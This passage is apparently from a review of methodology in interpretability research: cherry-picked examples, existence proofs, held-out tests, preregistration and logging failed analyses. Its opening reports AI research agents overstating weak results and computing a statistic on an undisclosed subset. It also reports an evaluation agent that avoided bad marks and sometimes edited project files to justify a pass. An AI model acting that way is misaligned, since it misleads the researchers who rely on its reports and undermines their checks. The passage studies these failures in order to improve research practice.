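- An agent replicating the IOI study wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published result.
- Another agent computed a correlation of 0.66 on the first 20 examples without mentioning the restriction. On the full dataset it was 0.72, so the undisclosed choice didn't even favour the agent.
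- In an agent's study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.
- One human project lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper.

The evaluation agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and another 51 that they had missed. It tended to avoid giving bad marks, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one reviewing each project. The study is good evidence that running the code exposes errors that reading misses, but ten human projects are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

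### What examples can establish

Lindsey and colleagues defend their selected cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They compare interpretability to biology after the microscope, when biologists described what they saw through it before they had a general theory. On this view, the best measure of a method's value is what it allows researchers to discover.

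This is a good defence for claims of existence. If Haiku planned one rhyme, then it can plan, however many other poems gave no result. The claim needs no denominator because it isn't about how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples.

The defence still requires the chosen example to be right, which is harder to ensure after a wide search. If an analyst searches 100 prompts that contain no planning, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, about five will look like existence proofs. The example needs further tests that played no part in its selection, such as those Lindsey and colleagues ran after choosing a case.

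### Remedies that researchers have tried

The easiest remedy is to report the total number of cases from which the published examples were drawn. Lindsey and colleagues gave an approximate total, and Gao and colleagues gave an exact one, with three of 20 sparse circuits. The total is most useful when the sample isn't hand-picked. Patel and colleagues came closest to such a sample by searching filtered Wikipedia snippets, but people reviewed few of the graphs.

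Testing on held-out prompts helps catch explanations that fit only the examples they were based on. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and tests on new text have changed conclusions about Chinchilla's letter heads and a supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. Repeating the discovery step on new samples would also help, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that a single circuit estimate can be unstable.

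Preregistration means recording predictions, and what would count as success, before seeing the results. AI research venues didn't require it as of 2025, according to *Reproducibility*, but several 2026 studies used it voluntarily. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, fixed six predictions per model, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any held-out result for that model. It also reports the predictions that failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which examines the rules that models keep or lose during pretraining, lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also leaves the models from three extra training seeds unexamined for a later replication.

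*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) is about model merging rather than circuits, but it is an example of full reporting. Of its 14 predictions, seven held, four failed and three had split results. If the paper had reported only the successes, readers would have seen seven correct predictions out of seven.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many analyses until one works. This responds to the objection that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, as many patching experiments do. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and register the prediction afterwards, though a public record makes this riskier. Preregistration need not discourage exploration, since researchers can still explore if they label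 the results as exploratory.

For attribution graphs, it makes sense to preregister predictions after reading the graph and before intervening. An analyst could write down the strength and layers of each feature swap, the answer it should produce, and how many wrong predictions would count against the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this by fixing their labels and groupings before they intervened. Preregistration can't correct for choosing an easy behaviour to study, so it complements random sampling but doesn't replace it.

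Researchers do publish some negative results, such as the partial failure in Chinchilla and the absence of planning in Gemma-2-2B's couplet. These usually appear within a larger study, and there is no obvious place to publish an analysis that produced no explanation. Such a failure is also hard to interpret, because a more experienced analyst might have succeeded. A short log would take less work than a full paper. It could list each prompt attempted, the time spent and the reason for stopping, so that readers could calculate the share of attempts that succeeded and the hours spent on failed graphs.
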